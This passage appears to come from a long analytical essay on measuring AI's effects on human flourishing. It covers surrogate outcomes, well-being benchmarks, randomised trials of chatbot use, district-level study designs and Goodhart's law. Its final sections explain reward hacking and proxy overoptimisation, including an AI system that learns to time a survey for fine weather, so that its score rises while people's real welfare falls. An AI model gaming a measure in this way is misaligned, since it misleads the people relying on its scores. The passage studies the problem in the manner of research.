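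Practitioners are less enthusiastic about elaborate indices. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as using visits this week to predict visits in six months. They mostly cared about whether a surrogate led to the right decision, even if it got the size of the effect wrong. The officials can't use this kind of surrogate, because an eleven-year-old's life satisfaction is not a short-run version of her satisfaction at thirty-six in the way that this week's visits are of later visits.

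The index's reported margin of error also tends to be too small. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that analysts usually calculate it as if they knew the prediction equation exactly. Any error in the equation carries over to the forecast, and collecting data on more pupils narrows the margin of error without correcting the forecast.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

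Getting the direction of an effect wrong is a bigger problem than getting its size wrong. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose the AI system recommends a longer school day. Exam results rise by 1 unit, and each unit is worth 0.5 points of adult life satisfaction. But the longer day also takes away sleep and time with friends, and this costs 0.8 points by a route that has nothing to do with exams. The net effect is

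1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

Officials who looked only at exams would predict a gain of 0.5. They would be right that marks had gone up and that higher marks are good for people, but they would still be harming the pupils. If they had also recorded sleep and friendships, the index could have reflected the loss, but only because they had anticipated it.

In a 2013 paper, VanderWeele, who later developed the flourishing survey, described three ways the paradox can arise. The first is a direct harm like the one above. Another is a hidden common cause. Children with attentive parents tend to do well in exams and also tend to have good adult lives, so part of the apparent value of an exam mark comes from the parents. Raising marks at school does not change how attentive the parents are. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024),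 hidden causes of this kind lead the index to overestimate long-run effects, and short-term engagement with a product can rise while the number of people who keep using it falls.

Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate for people whose long-run outcomes don't depend on it, while worsening it for people whose outcomes do. Suppose that out of 100 pupils, 80 will join a family business whatever their marks, and 20 need good marks to get into university. The redesign raises marks by 5 points for each of the 80 and lowers them by 10 points for each of the 20. The average mark rises by 2 points, but the pupils who need good marks are less likely to get into university.

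The best-known real case comes from heart medicine. People with ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, are more likely to die of heart disease, so drugs that suppressed the arrhythmias were expected to save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how one such drug was approved because it suppressed arrhythmias, and how later trials found a significantly higher risk of cardiac death among the people who took it. The decisive evidence came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which heart attack survivors received either one of these drugs or a placebo.

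Doctors had good evidence for both halves of their reasoning, and more evidence of the same sort would not have exposed their mistake. They found it because CAST counted deaths as well as arrhythmias. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates the general point with cancer drugs. A shrinking tumour may predict longer survival, but if the dose that shrinks it most is also the most toxic, the patients whose tumours shrink may gain nothing.

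Early effects have also reversed on online platforms. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the filters against clickbait and other poor content. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months.

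Most of the workshop's participants thought that such reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates how common they are because they make good stories. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction had later become significant in the other. This is weaker evidence about schools and clinics than about buttons and notifications, for two reasons. Platforms tend to stop experiments that look bad early, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have become a gain. Their early and late measures are also usually both measures of use, whereas the officials would be predicting a contented adult life from a very different kind of measure.

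### Old links in a changed economy

To predict how today's eleven-year-olds will live at thirty-six, the officials use data on people who were eleven a quarter of a century ago. Those people left school and took their first jobs before AI systems could do much office work. If AI lowers the value of what exams test, the link between marks and adult life will weaken, which could reverse the verdict on the redesigned schools. In those schools, the gain from 10 extra points, at 0.01 each, outweighed the 0.05 lost from having half a friend fewer. If each point is worth only 0.004 to the new generation, the gain is only 0.04 and the overall result is a small loss. The school records would be the same in both cases. The life satisfaction answers may not be comparable either, since rescaling could change what a 7 means by the time these pupils answer at thirty-six.

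New programmes also break links between early and later outcomes that held for old ones. In the past, people who did well early often received more help later. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that an index built on such records counts the benefits of the later help as benefits of the early success, and therefore predicts too large an effect. For example, the older residents who did well at eleven may have gone on to win scholarships. If the region still has only 500 scholarships to give, a redesign that raises everyone's marks will not add more, but the equation will predict the benefits of a scholarship for every pupil whose marks improved enough.

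The workshop's participants generally agreed that an index works only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from changes to notifications can badly mislead a team that is changing how a feed ranks posts. An index also goes out of date within its class. One participant described teams that learned from past experiments that people who were active after 7 days were also active after 60, and then raised day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. The earlier link between the two had depended on people returning because they wanted to, rather than because of a notification.

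An AI guidance system raises a further difficulty because it keeps running. A training course ends, so researchers can hope that its whole effect shows up in the trainee's skills and early earnings. The region's system would advise on schools, housing and jobs for thirty years, and its developers would replace the underlying model many times. The effects of its advice in year twenty cannot pass through outcomes that officials recorded in year five, which violates the surrogacy assumption. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the method to continuing treatments by including the treatment itself in the prediction at each stage. It reports better results than existing methods in two experiments on WeChat, the Chinese social network, each with more than a million users. The extension helps when the treatment stays the same, but officials can't use it to predict what a model that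 nobody has built yet will recommend.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are immensely valuable for checking a surrogate. They count three months as long. The officials could follow this advice by treating every forecast as provisional. At year ten they would have the pupils' real results at sixteen instead of predictions, and could recalculate from those using data on young adults who had left school more recently. In California, too, the index stabilized as more quarters of data came in. By year ten, though, the region will already have lived with the redesigned schools for a decade.

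### How far ahead anyone can see

The officials could also ask people, or AI systems, to forecast the result directly. Good forecasters can take account of things that old school records don't contain, such as a planned factory or a new kind of AI model. AI systems have become very good at this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the benchmark's organisers in the summer of 2026, reports a similar result from tests of AI systems against people with outstanding forecasting records.

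These contests use questions that resolve within months so that the forecasts can be scored. A forecaster can answer hundreds of them, see which answers were wrong and improve. Someone who predicts what a school reform will do over thirty years may get one result in a career. The tie in these contests is therefore good evidence that the region could use AI forecasts of next year's hospital waiting times, but little evidence about forecasts of adult lives in the 2050s.

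Researchers have been able to score only a few long-range forecasts, with mixed results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The researchers chose these topics because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

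A simple model suggests why predictions become less accurate over longer periods. Suppose that conditions in the region at any date predict conditions five years later with a correlation of 0.8, which is very high for anything social, and that each period depends only on the one before it. After six periods, or thirty years, the correlation falls to 0.8⁶, about 0.26. Present conditions would then account for only about 7 percent of the variation in conditions thirty years later. Some things, such as a river, a language or a well-built hospital, last longer than this model allows, and the officials can predict more about those.

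### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a more radical worry in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Closing a clinic changes who sits next to whom in a waiting room, and so eventually who marries and which children are born. Those children will affect others for centuries. These unforeseeable effects are probably much larger than the foreseeable ones, so it may seem that the officials have no idea whether closing the clinic is right.

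Greaves thinks this version of the worry can be answered. The officials have no more reason to expect that closing the clinic will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that keeping it open will. The two possibilities cancel out in their expectations, so they can base their decision on the effects they do foresee.

Greaves is troubled by cases where there are real reasons on both sides. Better schools may lead the most capable young people to leave for the capital, which could empty the villages within two generations. The schools may also produce people who start firms and bring others back. There is some evidence for each effect, nothing guarantees that the two cancel out, and the officials may find that no particular probability seems right. Suppose the schools bring an expected gain of 0.05 points within thirty years, and the officials can say only that the expected later effect is between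 −0.2 and +0.3. The expected total effect is then between −0.15 and +0.35, so they don't know whether to expect good or harm.

One reply is that the officials should settle on their best estimate anyway. They have to choose some budget, and whichever they choose, they will be acting as if some estimates were more plausible than others, so it is better to write the estimate down where others can criticise it. This only partly answers Greaves's worry, because an estimate that could just as reasonably have had the opposite sign is a weak reason to close anything. But the officials' own test ends after thirty years, and within that time they can at least learn whether young people are leaving.

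Doubt about the forecasts is a reason to prefer plans that a later government can reverse. Keeping the six clinic buildings for ten years before selling them would let the officials reopen the clinics if the forecasts prove wrong. But the villagers would still have gone ten years without a doctor nearby.

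## Separating the effect of AI from everything else

Suppose the thirty years are over and the region's residents are clearly better off. The officials still have to work out how much of the improvement would have happened without the AI system. "AI's effect on flourishing" can mean how a model behaves in tests, what happens to the people who use it, or what happens to a society whose institutions follow its advice. Researchers have a lot of evidence about behaviour in tests, some about users, and very little about whole societies, which is the kind the officials need.

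### How models behave in tests

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions for AI models that covers VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. About 69 percent have one correct answer, and many come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, such as what to do after damaging a neighbour's property, and other language models grade the replies.

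Each of the seven dimensions gets three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for how well advice on other topics served it. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

None of the 28 models in the first round reached 90, a threshold that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 72, with 88 for finances and 43 for faith. Leaving out faith would raise its total to 78. VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing but does not count it as a component, so part of the score depends on a disputed definition. Gloo, the company that directed the research, describes a later version in *Flourishing AI Initiative* that grades answers from an explicitly Christian worldview. None of the 36 models tested on it scored above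 78 in June 2026.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got only 6 percent of the multiple-choice questions on character right, although guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. Yet its advice on moral dilemmas scored 85 out of 100, with GPT-4o mini itself among the graders. The awkward multiple-choice format, in which each question asks about two scenarios at once, may explain the low score. It is still hard to know which score better reflects the advice a user would get.

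The Flourishing AI Benchmark grades single replies, while a newer benchmark, ImpactBench, tests whole conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses 809 metrics, each a behaviour marked as good or bad. For every metric, a language model writes three situations and adapts each to a teenager and an adult, which gives six versions. A second model plays the user, with a hidden goal that puts pressure on the model under test. A third checks the transcript for the behaviour. Testing ten models this way takes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

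The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 percent of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning, where they avoided bad behaviour only 16.3 percent of the time. In one conversation, a model began by asking a student for their own ideas and ended up writing a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. Grading only the first reply would have missed this.

Outside experts reviewed 18 of the metrics, and their majority view matched the judge model's in 83.3 percent of cases. They agreed less with one another, scoring between 0.12 and 0.54, depending on the metric, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' rankings also shifted when the researchers changed the weights, and the researchers do not name an overall winner.

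ImpactBench involves no human users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the benchmark's scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and that a model can pass a test of support for users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. Hilliard and colleagues likewise say that only a long-term study could show whether people flourish because of a model's advice. The officials could use tests like ImpactBench to reject a model that flatters people or does their thinking for them, but not to learn whether residents' lives had improved.

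### What users report

Researchers can also ask users directly how AI has affected their lives. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79 percent said AI had a positive overall influence on their lives and about 4 percent said it had a negative one. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American adults a similar question for *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). Only 30 percent called AI's effect on their own lives positive, and 26 percent negative.

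Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap between the MIT and YouGov results. Poonsiriwong, in *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, describes the MIT survey as a pilot that looks at different kinds of AI use, so its sample may have a larger share of enthusiastic users than the general population. YouGov weighted its answers to represent adult citizens, so its figures are the safer guide for claims about Americans in general.

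Even in a perfect sample, people could not reliably report how AI has changed their lives, because they don't see the life they would have had without it. A woman who asks a chatbot for recipes knows that it saves her time, but she may not notice that she talks to her sister less now that she no longer rings her for recipes.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because if heavy users are lonelier, AI may have made them lonely, or lonely people may turn to AI. Following people over time helps a little, but many drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and resurveyed only 439 of them about a year later. Its statistical correction for the missing 63 percent depends on assumptions about why they left.

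### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets a treatment, so at the start the groups differ only by chance. The effect they can measure depends on what the comparison group does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 981 people randomly assigned to nine groups. All nine groups used ChatGPT, each with one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

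By the end of the study by Fang and colleagues, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that they cannot attribute either change to the chatbot, because every group used one and holidays or the change of season could have had the same effect. People who chatted longer each day were lonelier, but participants chose how long to chat, so this comparison has the same weakness as any other between heavy and light users.

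Two larger British trials also compared one use of AI with another. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had changed no more than that of the hobby group. This shows that advice can change what people do without making them measurably better off. Because both groups used a chatbot, the trial did not measure how either would have fared without one.

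Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a model warmer or colder by altering its internal activity, and had 2,028 people talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship. Their emotional health was no different from that of people with the colder versions, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. ImpactBench counts some similar behaviour, such as using pet names, as harmful. Such behaviour may prove harmful over a longer period, but no harm appeared in this month-long trial.

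*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave some of 486 American students a well-being app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Flourishing held steady among students with the app and fell slightly among those without it, but the groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress. The results are encouraging, though the students with the app may have felt better partly because someone was offering them help, and three of the six researchers have ties to the company that makes it. The trial also tested only one purpose-built app, and students on the waiting list may still have used other chatbots.

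To learn how AI in general affects people who already use it, researchers need some of them to stop. Giving AI to people who have never used it would show only how it affects beginners, and such people are becoming hard to find. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Both groups promised to abstain, which reduced the risk that people would report improvement just because they had given something up. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

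Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. That is a small change, which would reduce the share of a group above a given level of loneliness from 50 to about 46 percent. People who abstained also met more people in person, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the trial, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

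Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller change. About 86 percent of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, but correcting for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most.

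This is the best evidence here on the effect of everyday AI use, but participants gave up AI for only two weeks, while the rest of society, including their employers, doctors and friends, kept using it. A trial of this kind therefore cannot measure how AI affects people through the institutions around them. For example, the retired man in the village cannot opt out of a clinic closure, even if he has never used a chatbot.

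### Comparing one place with another

To study an institution, the officials need places that follow the AI system's advice and places that do not. The simplest design uses one comparison region and subtracts its change from their own. If average life satisfaction rises from 6.8 to 7.0 in the guided region and from 6.7 to 6.8 in the other, the estimated effect is

(7.0 − 6.8) − (6.8 − 6.7) = 0.1

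The regions can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if both would have changed by the same amount without the system. The officials can check whether the regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

A comparison region also helps correct for rescaling. If the worst and best lives people can imagine improve by the same amount in both regions, both sets of answers fall equally and the subtraction removes the shift. If each step on the scale grows instead, the subtraction is reliable only when both regions start at about the same level. The estimated effect then shrinks but keeps its sign. When the starting levels differ, the sign can change. For example, if the guided region starts at 8 and the other at 6, a true gain of 0.1 looks like a loss of 0.09 once each step is a tenth larger. The correction also fails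 if the system raises people's expectations, because the guided region's scale then changes faster and hides some of the gain.

With only two regions, any local event can ruin the comparison. If a large factory opens in one of them, nobody can separate its effect from the AI's. The officials could instead divide their own region into 40 districts of 25,000 people and introduce the system in stages, with a lottery deciding the order. This is a staggered rollout, like the one at the imaginary service firm with 2,000 changed jobs. At each stage, the districts that have not started serve as the comparison for those that have. Because every district eventually gets the system, this plan is easier to defend to residents than one that permanently denies it to some of them.

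The officials should compare a district that has just started using the system only with districts that are still waiting for it. Suppose the system's benefit grows by 0.1 points every year, and district A starts five years before district B. In B's first year, satisfaction rises by 0.1 points in both districts, so officials who treat A as a stable comparison will conclude that the system did nothing for B. Once the last district joins, there are no waiting districts left to compare it with.

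### When effects cross the boundary

A spillover occurs when the system's advice in one district changes lives in another. Suppose 20 districts adopt the system and improve their hospitals, and satisfaction there rises by 0.2 points. They recruit nurses from the 20 waiting districts, where satisfaction falls by 0.1. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.3, but the average gain across all 40 districts is 0.05. Spillovers can also make the comparison understate the benefit. If people in the waiting districts use the better hospitals and gain 0.1, the comparison gives 0.1, but the average gain is 0.15.

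The officials could leave a gap between guided and waiting districts, or use larger districts so that fewer people cross a boundary. They could also vary the share of guided districts across the region. If waiting districts do worse where most of their neighbours have the system, that would reveal the loss of nurses. But all three remedies either leave fewer units to compare or require more of them.

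The effect of AI is harder to isolate when everyone adopts it at once. The Medicare pilot covers six states, so researchers can compare them with others. But the AI advisors to the Emirati cabinet review matters for the whole federal government, so no part of the country is left for comparison. Researchers could instead compare the Emirates with a group of other countries, weighted so that their combined record matched the Emirates' before 2026, but they would need comparable yearly figures for many countries. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) draws on an index of that kind, which uses language models to classify about 10 billion tweets and has 32 indicators for 61 countries. But the series covers only 2011 to 2023, before the cabinet approved its system, and people who post tweets with their location attached are an unusual sample of any country.

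Some effects of AI also reach every country at about the same time. If AI removes entry-level office jobs worldwide, young people may suffer in both the guided country and the comparison countries. Subtracting the change in the comparison countries from the change in the guided country then removes that harm from the estimate.

### How small an effect the region could detect

Suppose the 20 districts that win the lottery get the system now and the other 20 wait ten years. The officials survey 1,000 residents in each district at the start and end of that period. The comparison is uncertain because each survey average has some sampling error and because districts also change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a factory closing.

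A standard approximation for the smallest effect that the officials could reliably detect is

2.8 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of districts in each group and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in district averages. With the factor of 2.8, a real effect of this size would come out statistically significant about four times in five. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, sampling error contributes about 0.09 to *s*. Suppose the districts' own ups and downs over ten years have a standard deviation of 0.3. Together these make *s* about 0.31. (Errors of this kind combine as squares, so the total is less than their sum.)

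| Design | Smallest detectable effect, in points |
|---|---|
| One guided region and one comparison region | 1.2 |
| 40 districts, 1,000 people surveyed in each | 0.28 |
| 40 districts, everyone surveyed | 0.27 |
| About 310 districts, 1,000 people surveyed in each | 0.10 |

The figure for two regions assumes that they vary as much as the districts do and that the officials know this from past records. Even then, the officials could miss an effect larger than the 0.84 points that people lost on becoming unemployed in the German panel. Surveying more people in the same 40 districts hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the variation caused by factory closures. More districts would help, but 310 of them would have only about 3,200 people each, and far more residents would work, study or see a doctor across a boundary. The assumption about local ups and downs matters most, because if their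 standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, officials could detect an effect of 0.12 with the 40 districts.

Real gains may be much smaller than any of these. In the earlier example, better schools and closed clinics together produced a net gain of 2,500 WELLBYs a year. Spread over a million residents, that is 0.0025 points each, less than a hundredth of what the 40-district design could detect. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore be weak evidence that the system was useless, and it could not rule out a serious loss for a few thousand villagers. The officials would be more likely to detect that loss by comparing villages that lost a clinic with similar villages that kept one.

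### Thirty years of waiting

Ten years is long enough to see how the six-year-old is doing at sixteen. Measuring the system's effect on her at thirty-six would require some districts to go without it for thirty years. If the last district adopted it after ten years, the final comparison would be between people with thirty years under AI guidance and people with twenty.

A thirty-year wait would be hard to maintain. If the early results were good, residents of the waiting districts would demand the system, and if they were bad, the guided districts would want to drop it. Officials in the waiting districts would also have ordinary chatbots. If the system added 0.4 points and those chatbots added 0.2, the measured difference would be only 0.2, too small for the 40-district design to detect reliably. Zhao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. About a fifth of the fourteen-day participants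 who finished the trial had broken the rules, despite blocking software and a payment for compliance.

The officials could learn something sooner by studying how the system's advice changes their decisions. Before seeing the advice, they could write down what they would do without it. If they had already planned to close four of the six clinics, the advice accounts for at most two closures. They could estimate the effect of those two closures, using surrogates for the outcomes that take decades to appear. They could also withhold the advice altogether for some decisions, chosen by lottery.

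This approach doesn't require any district to wait thirty years, but it becomes less reliable with time. Officials who know that advice is coming may put less thought into their first answer. Officials who have used the system for ten years will have learned from it, and newer colleagues may never have planned a budget without it. Their first answers will then no longer show what the region would have done if it had never adopted AI.

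## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Suppose the officials have a flourishing score that is right on average, and they use the AI system to find the budget that raises it most. A budget can score highly because residents would do well under it or because the score overestimates how well they would do. If the system compares a handful of budgets, the errors will probably be ordinary in size, but a search through millions will also turn up the rare budgets whose scores are far too high, and the system will rank those at the top.

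### Four ways a measure fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each in a sentence, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, covers the regressional and extremal kinds in more detail.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy and its goal are never perfectly correlated, so the highest scores are partly luck. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. If the region gives its grants to the ten youth clubs whose members report the highest life satisfaction, some of those clubs will be excellent and others will have happened to survey their members in a good week.

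In extremal failure, optimisation pushes people outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Residents who see friends three evenings a week may be happier than those who see them once. A housing plan that fills all seven evenings with communal meals goes beyond anything in the data, and many residents might hate it.

Causal failure occurs when a proxy and a goal rise together but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as with exam marks that partly reflect how attentive a child's parents are. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton give a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be long, so software trained to grade answers may learn to favour long ones, and a chatbot trained on those grades then writes longer answers that are no better.

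Adversarial failure requires someone or something to manipulate the proxy. A head teacher might send unhappy pupils on a trip on survey day, and an AI system that schedules the survey might learn to send it out in fine weather. Gao and his co-authors thought the models in their experiments were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

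### When the best score is partly luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write the score as

score = goal + error

Suppose the true effects of all possible budgets on average life satisfaction follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true effects. The real share of any apparent gain is then, on average,

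variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2

The best of 100 budgets will appear to gain about 0.35 points and deliver about 0.18. The best of 10,000 will appear to gain 0.54 and deliver 0.27. The officials always get half of the apparent gain, but a wider search still finds better budgets.

*Embedded Agency* describes this as apparently the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct for them. The correction can change which budget ranks first. Suppose one budget has a forecast gain of 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.2, and another has a forecast gain of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05. The expected real gains are 0.06 and 0.16, so the officials should choose the second budget despite its lower forecast.

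This works because very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Real forecasts can go wrong by much more, for instance when someone enters a village's incomes in pence instead of pounds. Suppose the errors instead follow a power law, in which an error of more than 2 points is a quarter as likely as one of more than 1 point, and each further doubling divides the likelihood by four again. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

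If the true effects stay as before but the errors follow this kind of power law, budgets that appear to gain 1 point really gain about 0.03 on average, and those that appear to gain 2 points gain about 0.015. A true gain of 1 point would be ten standard deviations from the average, which practically never happens, while an error of 1 point is only rare. Almost every very high score is therefore due to error, and the higher of two such scores belongs, on average, to the slightly worse budget. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed, but a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores when the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's.

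### Benign, weak and strong regimes

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use this research to distinguish three regimes, according to how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's:

- In the benign regime the goal has the heavier tail, so exceptional scores mostly reflect exceptional results, and optimisation remains useful. Bringing clean water to a town that has none might be such a result.
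- In the weak regime the error's tail is heavier. The correlation between score and goal fades among the top options, and further optimisation achieves nothing.
- In the strong regime the correlation turns negative, and the expected value of the goal falls as the score rises. In the worst case it falls without limit.

The correlation can be misleading on its own. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases where the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising, as happens when goal and error are both normally distributed. The scores of the ten best budgets out of 10,000 are so close that their order is mostly noise, but all ten are still likely to be much better than an average budget.

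Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Optimising the score then drives the goal down to its minimum, and a thinner tail only makes it fall faster. Something similar could happen in the region if the people with the least hope overstate their well-being most. The villages with the highest scores would then include some of the worst places to live, and officials who copied them would make life worse elsewhere.

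Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle, since nobody can find the breaking point in advance. That premise is hard to dispute, because anyone who could describe the error exactly would remove it. The claim about the default is less secure, because the proofs cover only particular distributions. Survey scales also have a maximum, so errors cannot grow without limit. If residents average 7 out of 10, no plan can appear to gain more than 3 points, although most of a 3-point gain might still be error.

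### When the measure leaves something out

Any list of what makes a life good is likely to be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system optimises some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation service values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four squared scores at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

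Suppose the service begins with diverse content and a healthy community, and the system then moves attention steadily towards the two rewarded attributes:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Rewarded score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

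At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement quality were too low. The rewarded score keeps rising after total value has peaked, and its last rise of about 0.1 reduces total value by almost 2 points. A designer who watched only the rewarded score would see steady improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer picks, under these conditions:

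- The system pursues a fixed proxy as far as it will go, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

How much the officials should worry depends on the last condition. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. A budget that ignores the colour of the region's benches can't do much harm by changing it. But autonomy, which VanderWeele's six domains leave out, could fall almost to nothing while all six rose.

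### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies where a higher score never means a worse result. They call a proxy and a goal "hackable" if, for some pair of policies (ways for a system to act), the proxy favours one and the goal favours the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of clean rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not safe, because a clean attic, worth 1 point, would earn more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

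Safe proxies disappear once the system may choose any policy, including random mixtures. Suppose the region has three plans:

| Plan | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the plans correctly. But a coin toss between the best plan and the worst has an expected value of 5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the coin toss above the middle plan, while the residents should prefer the middle plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy avoids such conflicts only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same score.

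For any finite list of policies, there are always useful safe proxies that differ from the goal. Officials who choose between three named plans, without randomising between them, could rely on the proxy in the table. The theorem provides no method for recognising such a proxy when they don't know the true values.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a proxy fails it by ranking a single pair badly, even if no search would ever find that pair. They also point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must first be correlated with the goal under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than the reference policy would have. For the region,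 a natural reference is whatever the officials would have done without the system. The threshold is a more useful standard, though a system could meet it and still fail to do most of the good it could have done.

### A fixed goal and a very capable system

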